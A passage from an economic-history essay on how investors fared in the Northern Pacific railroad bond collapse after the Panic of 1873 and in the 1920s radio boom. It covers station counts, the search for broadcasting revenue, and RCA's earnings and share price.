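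During construction, the Northern Pacific used money from new bond buyers to pay interest to earlier ones, as its mortgage allowed. Interest on the $30 million of bonds that Jay Cooke's firm had reportedly sold by the end of 1871 came to about $2.2 million a year in gold. This is defensible for a short time, because a half-built railroad can't earn much, but bond sales had to continue until the line earned its interest, which was years away. When sales slowed, Cooke's bank covered the shortfall. In the fall of 1872, according to Liberty Street Economics, his partner Harris Fahnestock objected that it was cruel to depositors to use their money to support the railroad's bonds. Fahnestock wanted the Northern Pacific to borrow on the open market at whatever price it could get, but a near-panic that September had made this impossible.

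### The Panic of 1873

Money for new track had become scarce before the panic began. In the first nine months of 1873, railroads laid 2,897 miles of main line, 44% less than in the same months of 1872, according to FRED's *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*. Revelations about the Union Pacific's construction company had also made investors warier and Congress less willing to help.

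On September 11, 1873, The New York Times asked how railroad crews and settlers would manage on the Northern Pacific's route when thousands of soldiers could barely hold their line of march there. Financial History (2023) suggests that this editorial may have ended the boom, though the slump in track-laying shows that the boom was already weakening. On September 18, Jay Cooke & Company suspended withdrawals in New York and Philadelphia. The firm blamed two weeks of heavy withdrawals and a mood that had affected all firms "closely identified with new railroad enterprises".

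The firm had taken deposits that customers could withdraw at any time and tied up much of the money in a railroad that could not repay it soon. Other banks and brokers held railroad securities too, and outsiders did not know how many. Stock prices fell by about 25%, and railroads that needed short-term loans could not get them.

Some professionals had seen the danger. Financial History describes a 2008 paper by Scott Mixon, who found that the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price) reflected the possibility of a crash. Options on the riskier stocks cost more, and bond and option prices indicated that the same railroads were in trouble. This evidence concerns traders in New York and reveals little about the people who bought $100 bonds through a local bank and had no use for options.

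#### How many railroads failed

Accounts of the number of bankruptcies differ. According to Legends of America's *Financial Panic of 1873*, a popular history, about 55 railroads had failed by November 1873 and another 60 by the first anniversary of the crisis. Another common figure is 89 bankruptcies among 364 railroads within two years. The 364 cannot be every railroad in the country, since the Census Office found 1,174 companies that owned finished lines in 1880, many of them small. The figure therefore does not show that a quarter of all railroads failed.

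The share of bonds in default is a better measure of what investors suffered. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, built a record of American corporate bonds from 1866 to 2008, reading through old issues of the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, a weekly business newspaper, for the early years. For each year they divided the face value of the bonds that ran into trouble by the face value of all the bonds listed at the start of the year. The rates were:

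- 14.3% in 1873
- 16.3% in 1874
- 5.3% in 1875
- 5.9% in 1876

The first three add up to 35.9%, compared with 12.9% for the worst three years of the Great Depression. The data exclude financial firms, but this hardly matters for the 1870s, because nearly all the companies with listed bonds were railroads.

Giesecke and colleagues count a company's bonds as in default as soon as it misses an interest payment, it comes under court supervision or its bondholders form a committee. The 35.9% therefore measures the share of bonds in trouble, not how much money their owners lost. As a rule of thumb for the whole period, the researchers assume that bondholders lose half of a bond's value in a default.

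Over the 143 years, about 1.5% of bonds defaulted each year on average. The extra income on Cooke's bonds would have roughly covered that rate, so the yield would have looked fair to someone who knew the long-run average. But defaults clustered after building booms, and Cooke was selling at the end of one.

#### What a court did with a bankrupt railroad

No permanent federal bankruptcy law existed, and breaking up a railroad to pay its creditors would have destroyed most of its value. Courts developed a substitute called receivership. A creditor asked a federal judge to appoint a receiver, who kept the trains running while looking for a buyer. The court eventually held a foreclosure sale and paid creditors from the proceeds. Judges could also let a receiver borrow money that would be repaid before older debts, which kept a line running at the expense of existing bondholders.

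The receivers were usually company insiders. Giesecke and colleagues cite an 1898 study by Henry Swain, who found insiders in charge of 138 of the 150 receiverships he examined since 1870. Insiders knew the business, but they also had reasons not to look too closely at why it had failed.

Economists disagree about how much the defaults hurt the rest of the economy. Cotter (2021), in *Off the Rails*, finds that local banks affected by railroad defaults after 1873 lost deposits and made fewer loans, and that receivers lacked the legal powers to keep railroads fully working. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2014), in *Macroeconomic effects of corporate default crisis*, find that over 150 years default crises did far less economic harm than banking crises. Both results can be right, because a bank failure and a wave of defaults came together in 1873, and local banks holding railroad bonds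 suffered from both. The end of construction also mattered, because expanding the network had employed about a tenth of America's non-farm workers and used about half the output of its metal industry, according to Virginia Tech's teaching module *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*.

### What happened to the Northern Pacific's bondholders

The Northern Pacific could not pay the interest due at the start of 1874. It had roughly 550 miles of track in two sections more than a thousand miles apart, one from Lake Superior to the Missouri River and the other on the Pacific coast. In April 1875 a court put the company into receivership, with its president, George Cass, as receiver. That August a committee of bondholders bought the railroad at the foreclosure sale.

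Under the reorganization plan, bondholders exchanged their bonds and unpaid interest for preferred stock, which receives dividends before common stock does. The old owners kept common stock, although their claims had ranked behind the bondholders'. The bondholders, who had bought a supposedly safe fixed income for thirty years, now owned most of a railroad in thinly settled country and would receive income only when it made a profit.

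This was a reasonable rescue, because with almost no interest to pay the company could survive on the little traffic it had, while selling it for scrap would have brought very little. But the preferred stock paid nothing until the early 1880s. If the company had paid the interest it promised, a $1,000 bond would have brought $584 in gold from 1874 through 1881.

The company's land helped some investors. The company accepted its preferred stock at face value as payment for land in Minnesota and Dakota, though the stock traded far below that. An investor who bought stock with a face value of $1,000 for $200 could exchange it for 250 acres priced at $4 an acre, so each acre cost him 80 cents. Cass and another director, Benjamin Cheney, exchanged bonds for more than 10,000 acres in the Red River Valley and hired an experienced wheat farmer, Oliver Dalrymple, to run the farm. Its large harvests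 advertised Dakota more effectively than Cooke's maps showing mild winters.

The land that Cooke advertised was valuable, and some of it was excellent, but it went to people who could afford to hold and farm thousands of acres. Someone in Philadelphia with a $100 bond could have claimed about 25 acres a thousand miles away, at $4 an acre, but more likely sold the stock at a loss to someone who wanted the land.

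The company finished its line to the Pacific in 1883, after new managers had sold new bonds. Those bonds ranked ahead of the preferred stock, so the company had to pay the new lenders before it paid the original bondholders who had kept their stock.

### Who gained from the track

In January 1873, eight months before the panic, the *Chronicle* argued that every well-built railroad in a suitable place "adds to the wealth of the whole country". It listed higher land values, new markets for farmers and cheaper travel, and reported an estimate that existing railroads created more wealth each year than new construction absorbed. Most of the listed gains go to landowners, farmers and travelers. Apart from the condition about a suitable place, the argument does not address whether a railroad can pay its interest.

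Economists call the gain to a project's owners its private return, and the gain to everyone, owners included, its social return. Fogel estimated that the Union Pacific's private return averaged 11.6% a year on the cost of the road during the 1870s, without counting government aid, and that its social return averaged 29.9%. People other than the owners therefore gained $18.30 a year for every $100 of cost, mainly through the higher value of land near the line. The railroad could charge farmers for that increase only where it owned the land.

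Fogel calculated the Union Pacific's 11.6% return by comparing the company's earnings with the cost of building the road. The company had issued securities with a total face value far above that cost. Anyone who bought them near face value earned less than 11.6%, because part of the price had gone to the construction company's owners.

In online notes to his book *Railroaded*, published by the Spatial History Project, the historian Richard White argues that the Union Pacific and Central Pacific could make money as regional railroads around Omaha and San Francisco, but not as a transcontinental line. He also thinks the companies' accounts are too corrupt to settle the question for either company. That doubt also applies to Fogel's estimate of the private return. Estimating the social return depends less on the accounts and more on land values, but it requires an assumption about what the land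 would have been worth without the railroad.

Fogel later asked a larger version of that question and concluded that output per person in 1890 was only a few percent higher than it would have been without railroads, because canals could have carried much of the traffic. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* describes the result. It is compatible with a social return of nearly 30% because that return was for one line, through dry country where canals were hardly an option. Elsewhere, many lines duplicated a waterway or another railroad, so high average returns on the best routes didn't justify building more miles.

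#### Building ahead of demand

The defenders also argue that a line that loses money at first may pay well once people move in. The invented extension above loses $105,000 in its first year. If its revenue grew by 10% a year, it would cover its interest after about eight years, and the losses by then would total about $480,000. The extension might be a good investment for an owner who could afford to wait. But if it is financed by bonds with interest due twice a year, the company goes bankrupt unless the old line earns enough to cover the losses.

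Albert Fishlow, an economic historian, tested this idea in a 1965 book on railroads before the Civil War. A railroad built ahead of demand should earn less at first than its capital could have earned elsewhere, and its earnings should rise as more people settle along the line. Fishlow found that most Midwestern lines of the 1850s did not fit this pattern. They earned reasonable returns early on because builders had gone first to the counties that already grew the most wheat and corn. Some farmers had moved there because they expected a railroad, so it had customers when it opened.

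Lloyd Mercer extended the inquiry to the western railroads that received land grants, where premature building is much more plausible. He estimated that the Central Pacific and its connected lines earned a private return of 12.9% without the land grant and 14.1% with it. These averages over a long period suggest that long-term investors there did well even without free land. The Northern Pacific's bondholders did not earn such returns, and their railroad had no equivalent of California at one end. A railroad can have a good long-run average return even if its original investors are wiped out in the first decade, because whoever buys the line at the foreclosure sale collects the later profits.

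The Independent Institute, a think tank, published a more modest defense, arguing that although the transcontinental railroads went bankrupt, it isn't clear that the money would have earned more elsewhere. Returns on capital were falling in Europe, and one study of 1870 to 1912 found that British investors did better with foreign railroads than with British ones. To show that the money was misspent, a critic would have to compare these securities with a portfolio of, say, utilities or manufacturers. That is a fair demand, but it sets a low standard for bonds that Cooke had sold as safe.

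### The next two booms

Building picked up again in 1879, when railroads added about 4,800 miles. They built far more in the 1880s than in the boom before 1873. The decade's new track totaled 71,000 miles according to CNN Money, and the annual figures on FRED add up to 74,720 miles for 1880 through 1889. Railroads added almost 13,000 miles in 1887 alone. Promoters who predicted a vast national network in the 1860s were right about its size.

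Investors' income followed much the same course as in the 1870s. Between 1882 and 1888, according to the Bureau of Statistics, railroad mileage grew by 35%, revenue by 23% and interest payments by 34%, while dividends fell from $102 million to $80 million. The average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile dropped from 1.24 cents to 0.91 cents. Shippers gained from the competition, as they had after 1873, and much of their gain came at shareholders' expense.

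Giesecke and colleagues identify three waves of railroad construction, in 1868–1873, 1879–1883 and 1886–1892, each followed by a period of high defaults. The last wave ended in the Panic of 1893, and the Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific, the Erie and the Santa Fe all went into receivership that year. By 1894, according to CNN Money, about a quarter of all railroads were bankrupt. The trains kept running, and mail-order firms such as Sears and Montgomery Ward used the cheap freight to build national businesses.

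Holders of Northern Pacific preferred stock, some of whom may still have been Cooke's original customers, had to pay an assessment in the 1896 reorganization to remain shareholders. Shareholders kept a stake while some ordinary creditors got nothing, and one of those creditors, Joseph Boyd, sued. In 1913 the Supreme Court ruled for Boyd, on the principle that a company's owners cannot keep an interest in it at the expense of creditors who rank ahead of them.

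## Radio station counts and the missing income from broadcasting

Most American radio stations in the early 1920s had no paying customers, unlike the railroads of the 1870s, which earned too little per mile but did charge passengers and shippers. Anyone with a receiver could listen for free, and stations could not shut out people who did not pay.

Engineers had noticed the problem long before broadcasting began. White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* quotes an 1898 review in a London electrical weekly, whose writer doubted that anyone would pay for "shouting to the world" if non-subscribers could listen for nothing. The inventor Guglielmo Marconi hoped that tuning would hide a signal from outsiders, but he underestimated how easily they could find it. His company did sell news by radio to passenger ships from 1904. It lost little money to eavesdroppers because, unlike broadcasts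 of speech and music, the news was protected by going out overnight in Morse code, which few people could read.

### The count from 1921 to 1930

The U.S. Department of Commerce issued the first broadcasting licenses in September 1921. The economist Hiram Jome, in *Economics of the Radio Industry* (1925), printed the department's monthly station totals up to August 1924. The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets* gives one figure a year, but not always for the same date. *AM Broadcast Band as of 1925* (2016) reproduces a magazine chart for November 1925. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which took over regulating broadcasting that March, reported how many stations it found on the air.

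| Date | Stations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of November 1921 | 5 | Jome |
| End of December 1921 | 28 | Jome |
| January 1, 1922 | 30 | Census Bureau |
| End of August 1922 | 508 | Jome |
| End of December 1922 | 576 | Jome |
| March 1, 1923 | 556 | Census Bureau |
| End of December 1923 | 527 | Jome |
| October 1, 1924 | 530 | Census Bureau |
| June 30, 1925 | 571 | Census Bureau |
| November 1, 1925 | 536 | *AM Broadcast Band as of 1925* |
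| Spring 1927 | 732 | Federal Radio Commission |
| June 30, 1927 | 681 | Census Bureau |
| June 30, 1928 | 677 | Census Bureau |
| June 30, 1929 | 606 | Census Bureau |
| June 30, 1930 | 618 | Census Bureau |

Modern accounts give two different pairs of numbers for the same boom. Scott and Walker (2016), in *Bringing radio into America's homes*, report that licensed stations rose from 28 to 570 during 1922. Both numbers appear in Jome's table, but 570 is the total for the end of January 1923. Taylor, in *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*, reports growth from 5 to 556 stations between 1921 and 1923. The 5 matches Jome's total for the end of November 1921, and the 556 is the Census Bureau's figure for March 1, 1923. The pairs differ mainly because the count multiplied more than fivefold in December 1921.

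The two official series differ slightly. Jome's total for the end of February 1923 is 581 stations, 25 more than the Census Bureau's count for the next day. One list may have dropped closed stations sooner than the other.

The starting figures are also low for a legal reason. From December 1, 1921, the Commerce Department allowed only stations with a certain commercial license and an assigned wavelength to broadcast to the public. According to United States Early Radio History, this barred amateur and experimental stations, and the first official list under the rule, in March 1922, had only 67 stations. Some of the stations counted as new in 1922 may therefore have broadcast earlier under another kind of license.

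Nearly all the growth in the number of stations came in the nine months after November 1921. Over the next two years the department licensed almost 600 more stations and removed 572 from its list, so the total rose by only 25. In 1923 it removed 298, more than half the number listed at the start of the year. Radio stations that ran out of money stopped broadcasting, and new ones usually took their place in the count, whereas bankrupt railroads usually kept running, so their miles stayed in the national total.

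The worst month was June 1924, when 81 stations closed. Jome blames demands for music royalties, demands from the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), growing competition and the summer drop in listening. He adds that many owners had begun to ask whether broadcasting paid.

The number of stations jumped again after July 1926, when it became clear that the Commerce Department had no legal power to assign wavelengths or refuse licenses. Stations moved to whatever wavelength they liked. By the following spring there were 732 stations on 89 wavelengths, about eight on each, and their signals interfered with one another. Henry Bellows, one of the new radio commissioners, said that people in every part of the country wanted fewer stations. At the commission's hearings, representatives of the radio industry opposed widening the broadcast band to make room for more.

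The licensed stations could not all broadcast at once. In June 1931, according to the trade magazine *Broadcasting*, 612 stations were authorized but only 420 operated at the same time in the evening. Counting stations also gave a small church transmitter the same weight as a powerful city station. Of the 555 stations in January 1925, only 138 had 500 watts or more.

### Who ran the stations, and what they cost

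On election night in 1920, the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse broadcast the results from East Pittsburgh, and nearby shops reported unprecedented demand for radio goods. Other sellers copied the idea. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* classed 224 of the 549 stations licensed on July 1, 1924, as advertising radio goods. The owners of these 224 included set makers, wholesalers, radio shops, garages that sold radio parts and 20 department stores. According to the magazine, the other stations advertised things ranging from the Gospel to $2 dinners with dancing. Their owners included colleges, churches, newspapers, hotels, chambers of commerce, monument dealers and a chiropractic school.

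Jome sent station owners a questionnaire about their reasons for broadcasting. The most common answer, given by 146 stations, was serving the public, but 100 of those gave another purpose too. Forty-four wanted advertising and good will, and 31 wanted to sell sets. Only two hoped to earn money by selling time on the air.

A small station was cheap to start. Of 106 stations that reported their installation costs to Jome, 51 had spent $3,000 or less, and most of these belonged to colleges and churches. Eight had spent more than $50,000, and one double station had cost $400,000. Of 92 stations that reported yearly running costs, 59 spent $3,000 or less and nine spent more than $25,000. Jome estimated that an owner paid about $75 a year for every $100 spent on installation.

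At first musicians often played for nothing, because radio was new and they liked the publicity, but then the better ones began to ask for pay. The society that represented composers and music publishers wanted $500 a year or more from many stations. Weeks (1962), in *Order Out of Chaos*, a doctoral thesis on early broadcasting, adds that some stations replaced their transmitters two or three times in five years.

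Stations took in very little money to cover these costs. Only three of 110 stations told Jome they received fairly regular contributions from listeners. The owner of a 500-watt station in the Middle West had put about $50,000 into it in a year and "never received back one dollar in cash returns". He stayed on the air because he had too much invested to give up. A newspaper told Jome that its station had not increased the paper's circulation, and other owners admitted they could not tell whether broadcasting helped them.

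For most stations, then, the revenue per unit in the valuation formula was zero, so counting 500 stations instead of 50 did not change the result. A set maker's station could still pay for itself through sales of sets. However, its programs also helped sell rivals' sets, and people who already owned a set could keep listening without buying anything more.

### Proposals for paying

Jome proposed that all radio manufacturers share the cost of broadcasting through a federal tax on their gross sales. The tax would support a limited number of powerful stations and the smaller ones that relayed their programs. In his example, the stations cost $900,000 a year, administration costs another $100,000, and the stations earn $130,000 from advertising and other sources, which leaves a gap of $870,000. A 2% tax would cover this if manufacturers' sales were $43.5 million, roughly the Census figure for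 1923. Jome expected manufacturers to pass the tax on to listeners in the price of a set.

Jome's example budget seems to have been too low. AT&T's station in New York cost about $250,000 to run in 1923, so his budget would have paid for fewer than four like it. He also assumed that the stations' own income, including advertising, would cover only about a seventh of their costs. The budget was hypothetical, not a forecast, but it shows how small a part advertising played in one economist's plans in 1925.

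In Britain, every household with a radio set owed the government ten shillings (half a pound) a year, and by late 1924 about a million had paid. The British Broadcasting Company received three-quarters of the money, or £375,000, plus a royalty from manufacturers on each set sold. It could not broadcast paid advertising. A count of stations in early 1925 would have put the American industry far ahead, with about 550 stations to Britain's 20, even though the British stations had a steady income and the American ones had hardly any.

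Jome thought a license fee would not work in the United States because rich and poor would pay the same amount, collection would be expensive, and many people would evade it. He acknowledged, though, that evasion was rare in Britain.

Gifts were another possible source of income. An automotive and electrical school in Kansas City sold tickets to an "Invisible Theater", from $1 for the second balcony to $10 for a box seat, although anyone could hear the programs without one. Jome reports that this approach had fair success there but little elsewhere. General Squier, an expert on sending radio signals over wires, proposed that hotels and apartment houses pipe programs to their rooms for a monthly fee. Jome objected that the plan would collect nothing from farmers or people who lived in houses.

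### AT&T's experiment and the founding of NBC

AT&T began promoting paid advertising in early 1922 and opened station WEAF in New York that year to try it. The company called the idea toll broadcasting. It worked much like a long-distance telephone call, in that AT&T supplied the transmitter and a customer paid for time to put on a program and mention its own name. According to Jome, WEAF charged $10 a minute or $400 an hour.

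At $400 an hour, the station needed to sell about 12 hours a week to cover its 1923 running costs of $250,000. It sold far less. An AT&T executive told Congress that WEAF's revenue, even with the license fees AT&T collected from other stations, was less than half its costs. The station was popular, receiving 54,000 letters and cards from listeners in one month, but Jome wrote in 1925 that it still did not pay.

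Other stations could not easily copy the experiment at first, because AT&T claimed that its patents gave it a monopoly on radio advertising. White describes a 1923 industry settlement that opened the way for these stations to sell time too. But a local station with a few thousand listeners had little to offer a national advertiser.

Networks made radio more attractive to large advertisers. AT&T linked distant stations by telephone wire so they could carry the same program. If a concert costs $2,000 to put on, a single station has to find an advertiser willing to pay that much for one city's listeners, while ten linked stations can spread the cost over ten cities. During the presidential campaign of 1924, stations across the country carried the same speeches, and large advertisers noticed. Some of AT&T's linked stations formed what became known as the Red Network in 1925, and Weeks dates the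 start of profitable broadcasting to about then.

Makers of radio goods were among the first sponsors. The National Carbon Company started a regular program in December 1923 to sell its Eveready batteries. Atwater Kent, which made radio sets, followed in 1925 with a concert hour that cost it $7,000 a week by the 1926–27 season, according to Scott and Walker. At that rate, 36 weeks of the program cost as much as running WEAF for all of 1923, although some of the $7,000 presumably went to the musicians.

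AT&T and the companies around RCA could not agree about their patents. In 1926 AT&T sold its radio stations to RCA, which started the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) that fall. A second national network, Columbia, soon followed. NBC sold sponsors a national audience, and a local station could carry its programs instead of producing its own. In *Stay Tuned*, a history of American broadcasting, Sterling and Kittross (1978) report that stations soon found it more profitable to join a network.

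Broadcasting began to earn substantial income about four years after the boom in station numbers. As the networks expanded, the number of stations fell from 732 in the spring of 1927 to 606 in mid-1929. The Census Bureau's advertising figures start in 1935, when sponsors spent $112.6 million on radio, more than half of it on the networks. The country had about 600 stations then, not many more than in early 1923.

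### Radio share promotions

Radio companies raised money differently from railroads. Jome found that they commonly issued shares with no face value and sold few bonds. Their investors were therefore not promised interest, so they could not take a missed payment as a sign that a company was in trouble.

In early 1923 a writer in *Radio Broadcast* described several companies that had sold or tried to sell shares to the public. One advertised a car fitted with the company's own radio set, but the electrician who had equipped the car testified that he had used Westinghouse and General Electric equipment. The company also presented a man as a former financial adviser to the bank J. P. Morgan & Company. He testified that he had never held the position, and he resigned from the radio company when he learned what its salesmen were saying about him.

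Another company prepared to sell $5 million of stock. Its founders knew almost nothing about radio, and its circular contained full-page pictures of New Jersey factories that belonged to other firms. The company changed its president three times in two or three months. It gave up the sale after the Better Business Bureau, which investigated misleading sales claims, put pressure on it. A third company had copied an established manufacturer's name almost word for word.

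According to the article, the sales literature of all these companies emphasized the huge profits of the telephone and telegraph industries and led buyers to think that radio might do as well. The writer objected that firms making radio apparatus had no "service" to sell. A telephone company bills its customers every month, but a radio maker that has sold a set must find another customer or persuade the same one to replace it.

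The objection was sound in 1923, and it applied to honest manufacturers as well as fraudulent ones. Broadcasting was the closest thing radio had to a telephone service, and nobody had yet found a dependable way to charge for it. The objection applied less well to RCA, which sold overseas messages and would later own NBC, though messages brought in only 6% of its revenue by 1924. Buyers of shares in small apparatus companies did not benefit from network advertising, because that income went to the networks and their stations.

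### Did investors price radio shares by the number of stations?

The support for this claim is mostly retrospective. Taylor compares the growth in stations with the rise in RCA's share price and adds that a company needed only the word "radio" in its name to make its shares shoot up. He names no buyer or broker of the time who said so. His example is Kolster Radio, whose shares rose from $10 to $95 between 1927 and 1929 and fell below $1 by 1930. The example is not evidence about station counts, because Kolster made receiving sets and investors could have been betting on sales of those.

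*Radio Broadcast* reports that share circulars of the time pointed to telephone and telegraph profits as a comparison. The circulars came from disreputable sellers, and respectable brokers may have argued differently. Jome does not settle the matter, because he lists radio securities among the subjects he had to leave for others to study.

Station counts did have one sensible use for an investor in 1922, which was to judge whether broadcasting would keep up with demand for radio sets. Sets were worthless without programs, and Scott and Walker mention fears that broadcasting would fall behind. Hundreds of new stations were good evidence that it would not. Once most people could hear something worth listening to, another hundred stations added little, and by 1927 new stations were making reception worse.

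The timing also counts against the claim. Adjusted for the 1929 split, RCA's share price rose about thirteenfold between January 1926 and September 1929. The number of stations rose 13%, from 536 in November 1925 to 606 in June 1929, and was falling during the last two years of the rise in RCA's price.

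## Radio sets in homes and the price of RCA shares

The number of homes with a radio fits RCA's share price better than the number of stations does, because ownership kept growing throughout the boom. By Scott and Walker's figures, less than 1% of American homes had a set in 1922, 16.0% in 1926 and 45.8% in 1930. But ownership went on rising after the share price collapsed. It reached 67.3% in 1935, when RCA's shares sold for as little as $4, down from a 1929 high of $114.75.

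### Old shares and new shares

Popular accounts of RCA mix prices from before and after the five-for-one split of 1929. Adjusted for the split, the January 1926 price of $43 becomes $8.60, and the September 1929 price of $568 becomes $113.60.

The entry "Radio Corporation of America" in the trade yearbook *Radio Annual* (1938) gives a share price high of $420 for 1928 and $114.75 for 1929. A reader who missed the five-for-one split would conclude that the price had fallen by almost three-quarters. In new shares the 1928 high was $84, so the high rose by 37%. Missing the split can also exaggerate the crash. The old shares reached $549 before the split, and the new ones fell to $2.50 in 1932, which looks like a loss of 99.5%. Adjusted for the split, the loss was 97.7%, which left an investor with five times as much money as the unadjusted prices imply.

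All the prices and earnings in this table are for new shares, and the earnings are after preferred dividends.

| Year | Homes with a radio | Highest price | Lowest price | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 16.0% | – | – | $0.57 |
| 1927 | – | – | – | $1.23 |
| 1928 | – | $84.00 | $17.05 | $3.20 |
| 1929 | – | $114.75 | $26.00 | $1.58 |
| 1930 | 45.8% | about $69 | under $12 | $0.02 |
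| 1931 | – | $27.50 | about $5 | –$0.34 |
| 1932 | – | – | $2.50 | –$0.49 |
| 1935 | 67.3% | about $13 | $4.00 | –$0.01 |
| 1937 | – | about $13 | about $5 | $0.41 |

Between 1926 and 1930 the proportion of homes with a radio almost tripled. Over the same period RCA's earnings per share rose from 57 cents to $3.20, then fell to 2 cents. People who bought shares in 1929 were looking at the rise in earnings.

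### Where RCA's income came from

RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors of Radio Corporation of America* (1929) breaks down the company's income for 1928. The figures for 1925 to 1927 come from its *Annual Report of the Directors* for 1927, and those for 1929 come from its *Annual Report of the Radio Corporation of America for the year 1929*, which has no breakdown. The table leaves out small items such as rent, and preferred dividends in 1925 and 1926 are assumed to be the same as in 1927.

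| Millions of dollars | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of apparatus | 46.3 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 86.9 | – |
| Overseas messages and ship radio | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 | – |
| Patent royalties | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 6.4 | – |
| Gross income from all sources | 51.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 101.9 | 182.1 |
| Profit after reserves and tax | 2.9 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| Left for common shareholders | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 10.4 |

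RCA mainly sold radio sets, tubes and loudspeakers, which brought in 85% of its gross income in 1928. The broadcasts that made the sets worth having brought it little income. RCA's accounts covered only companies it owned outright, and until 1930 it shared ownership of its network, NBC, with the electrical manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse.

RCA's gross income rose by 79% in 1929, apparently in large part because the accounts now included the Victor Talking Machine Company, a maker of phonographs and records that RCA had just bought. RCA took in $80 million more than in 1928, but its costs rose by $84 million.

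The purchase also put new claims ahead of the common shareholders. For each Victor share, RCA gave one new common share, $5 in cash and one "B" preferred share that paid $5 a year. Preferred dividends rose from $1.4 million to $5.5 million in 1929. This increase accounted for about half of the $8.1 million drop in earnings left for common shareholders, and lower profit accounted for the rest. Those earnings were also spread over 6.58 million common shares, about 800,000 more than the equivalent number in 1928. In the valuation formula, N had gone up, but so had the claims of other investors and the number of shares, S.

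General Electric and Westinghouse had also advanced $32 million to Victor. In 1930 RCA settled this debt and acquired the two companies' radio factories, their manufacturing rights and their stakes in NBC and other businesses. It paid with 6.58 million new common shares, doubling the total to 13.16 million. The deal gave the two electrical companies a majority of RCA's stock, according to Time's *Deals in Radio*. A shareholder who owned 1% of the common stock at the end of 1928 and bought no more now owned 0.44%, though of a larger company with its own factories.

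### What the peak price required

When RCA shares reached $114.75 in September 1929, the latest full-year earnings available to buyers were those for 1928. Time magazine had reported them as $15.98 a share, or $3.20 per new share, which gave a price-earnings ratio of about 36. The same price was about 73 times the 1929 earnings of $1.58 a share, but nobody could have calculated this ratio at the time because RCA did not publish its 1929 accounts until March 1930.

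RCA had never paid a dividend on its common stock, so buyers could make money only if the price rose or dividends began. Suppose a buyer at the peak wanted 10% a year for ten years and received no dividends:

1. At $114.75, the 6.58 million common shares were worth $755 million.
2. Growing at 10% a year, that becomes $1,958 million after ten years.
3. If the shares then sold for 15 times earnings, RCA would need to earn about $131 million a year for its common shareholders.

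The earlier formula gave a ratio of 15 for a company growing at 5% a year, which would be a respectable rate for a big company in a settled industry. More generous assumptions make the target easier to reach.

| Return the buyer wants each year | Price-earnings ratio after ten years | Yearly profit needed for common shareholders | Compared with 1928 | Compared with 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | $131 million | 7.1 times | 12.6 times |
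| 10% | 25 | $78 million | 4.2 times | 7.5 times |
| 6% | 25 | $54 million | 2.9 times | 5.2 times |

The last row might have looked possible in 1929, since RCA's profit for common shareholders had grown twelvefold in three years. But a buyer willing to accept 6% a year could have put the money somewhere safer.

The first row is much harder to defend. In 1928, its best year, RCA had 18 cents of each dollar of gross income left for common shareholders. At that rate, $131 million of profit would take about $720 million of gross income. Americans bought at most 3.5 million radio sets in 1929, so RCA would have needed about $206 of gross income for every set sold by any company. Some of that could have come from phonographs, film equipment and messages, but RCA would still have had to become a far larger company.

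These sums also assume that RCA would issue no more stock. After the number of shares doubled in 1930, RCA would have needed $261 million a year, under the assumptions in the first row, to give each share the same return. The factories and patents it received for the new shares could have brought in part of that.

### Saturation

A set maker has to find new buyers every year, so its sales can fall even while the number of homes with radios rises. Suppose 12 million homes have a set, and another 3 million buy their first one next year, followed by 2 million and then 1 million in the next two years. The number of homes with a set rises to 18 million, but yearly sales to new owners fall by two-thirds. Eventually the market reaches saturation, when most households that will ever buy a set have one, and makers mainly sell replacements. If a set lasts nine years, 18 million homes buy 2 million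 replacements a year.

The actual figures show a milder version of this. The proportion of homes with a radio rose by about 7.5 percentage points a year between 1926 and 1930, and by 4.3 points a year from 1930 to 1935. With 28 million families, that is a drop from about 2.1 million first-time buyers a year to 1.2 million.

Berkeley Cater, the chief statistician of a New York brokerage firm, calculated in *The Investor Looks at Radio* (*Radio Broadcast*, April 1930) that at least 12 million of the country's 24 million homes already had a radio set. Cater expected that several million of the others would never be able to afford one and that a few would never want one. The industry had sold between 3 million and 3.5 million sets in 1929, and at that rate it would reach every likely buyer within a few years.

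Cater also estimated that the industry's factories could make more than 15 million sets a year. That was at least four times what the public bought in 1929, and enough to supply every home without a radio in under ten months. Manufacturers were carrying over more than a million unsold sets, and prices had already dropped sharply in some large cities.

Cater saw two ways to keep selling radios as the home market became saturated. One was exports, which had nearly doubled to $23 million in 1929, but American sets were expensive in Europe and often designed for the wrong wavelengths. The other was to improve radios so much that owners would replace them, since radios, unlike cars, hardly wore out apart from their tubes and batteries. Cater did not know whether improvement would come faster than saturation.

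Cater used the count properly, comparing the number of homes with sets to the number that might buy one and asking how many more sets could be sold. But the article came out six months after the crash, when it was easy to be pessimistic. The editor of *Radio Broadcast* inserted a note saying that the leftover sets were selling at a satisfactory pace.

#### What the trade could see before the crash

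Some warning signs appeared in sales figures from before October 1929. In *Let's Look at Radio's Largest Year*, Phillips reported a survey of dealers covering the twelve months to the end of June 1929. About 38,500 dealers sold 3 million sets, more than in any earlier year, and bought only 94,000 more than they sold. Yet their stocks were 24% larger than a year earlier at the end of March, and 31% larger at the end of June.

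Phillips was not alarmed by the figures, and 94,000 sets was only 3% of a year's sales. But the survey covered only sets in shops, not those in factories and warehouses. It also showed that sales were seasonal, with dealers selling 1.18 million sets in the last three months of 1928, about 39% of the year's total. In 1929 the stock market crashed at the start of the busy season, after manufacturers had built up their supplies for it.

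RCA ended 1929 with an inventory of $21.8 million in finished tubes, sets, phonographs and records, and sold half of it in the next three months. Cater accepted that the crash had reduced sales in November 1929 but thought it had mainly revealed that the industry was unsound.

#### Rival makers and falling prices

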